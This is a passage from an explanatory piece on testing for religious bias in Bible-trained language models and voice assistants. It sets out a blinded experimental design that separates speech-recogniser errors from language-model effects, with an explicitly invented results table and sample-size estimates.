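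The best approach is to give the Bible-trained model and the comparison model the same post-training, and to question both before and after it. If their answers to direct questions differ before post-training but not after, the tester should try indirect questions and add a second turn in which the user disagrees. A model without post-training may not answer questions, so for that stage the tester could compare the probabilities it assigns to religious and secular endings of the same sentence.

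### A test for voice assistants

In a voice assistant, a religious answer can come from the language model or from a speech recogniser that transcribed *profit* as *prophet*.

A recognition error can also affect the answer less directly. In *FaithfulBench*, one line about the user's faith changed the advice considerably. If a recogniser wrongly adds "Lord" to a question about a sick brother, the language model may treat the user as a believer and recommend prayer. An inserted verse could have a similar effect. Kadous and colleagues describe experiments by Hwang in which adding scripture to the prompt made larger models, but not smaller ones, choose the virtuous option more often in a test of moral choices.

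To separate these causes, the tester needs two recognisers and two language models, with one of each trained on scripture and the other on comparable secular text:

1. Record several people asking everyday questions that don't mention religion, including some with words that sound like religious ones.
2. Type the correct wording of each question into both language models.
3. Run the recordings through both recognisers and give each transcript to both language models, starting a new conversation every time.
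4. Save the transcripts and the written answers, leaving out the synthesiser.
5. Have readers who don't know which models produced the answers mark those that give a religious reason or state a religious belief.

The results might look like this, with invented figures for the share of religious answers:

| How the question reached the language model | Secular language model | Bible-trained language model |
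|---|---|---|
| Typed | 4% | 10% |
| Through the secular recogniser | 5% | 11% |
| Through the Bible-trained recogniser | 7% | 14% |

The top row shows the effect of the language model alone, which is six percentage points. The secular recogniser adds one point, presumably through ordinary mistakes. With the secular language model, the Bible-trained recogniser adds another two points, which come entirely from its transcripts. With the Bible-trained language model it adds three, so that model may be slightly more likely to respond to a religious word transcribed by mistake. One can check this in the saved transcripts, because the extra religious answers should follow transcripts with errors.

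A test would need about 280 independent questions to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference between 4% and 10%, and about 2,200 for a difference between 5% and 7%. Giving every system the same questions would probably reduce both numbers, but a tester with a small budget may still be able to detect only the larger difference. In that case it would make sense to include more questions with words that recognisers confuse, and to report those results separately so that they don't exaggerate how often the problem occurs in normal use.

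Some newer assistants process speech directly, without a separate recogniser, so they produce no transcript to inspect. The tester can still compare typed and spoken versions of each question, and can also ask the system to transcribe the spoken version in a separate conversation. If it transcribes *profit* correctly but gives a religious answer only to the spoken version, it may have interpreted the word differently when composing its answer, or responded to something in the speaker's voice. Playing the same question in several voices would help to distinguish these explanations.
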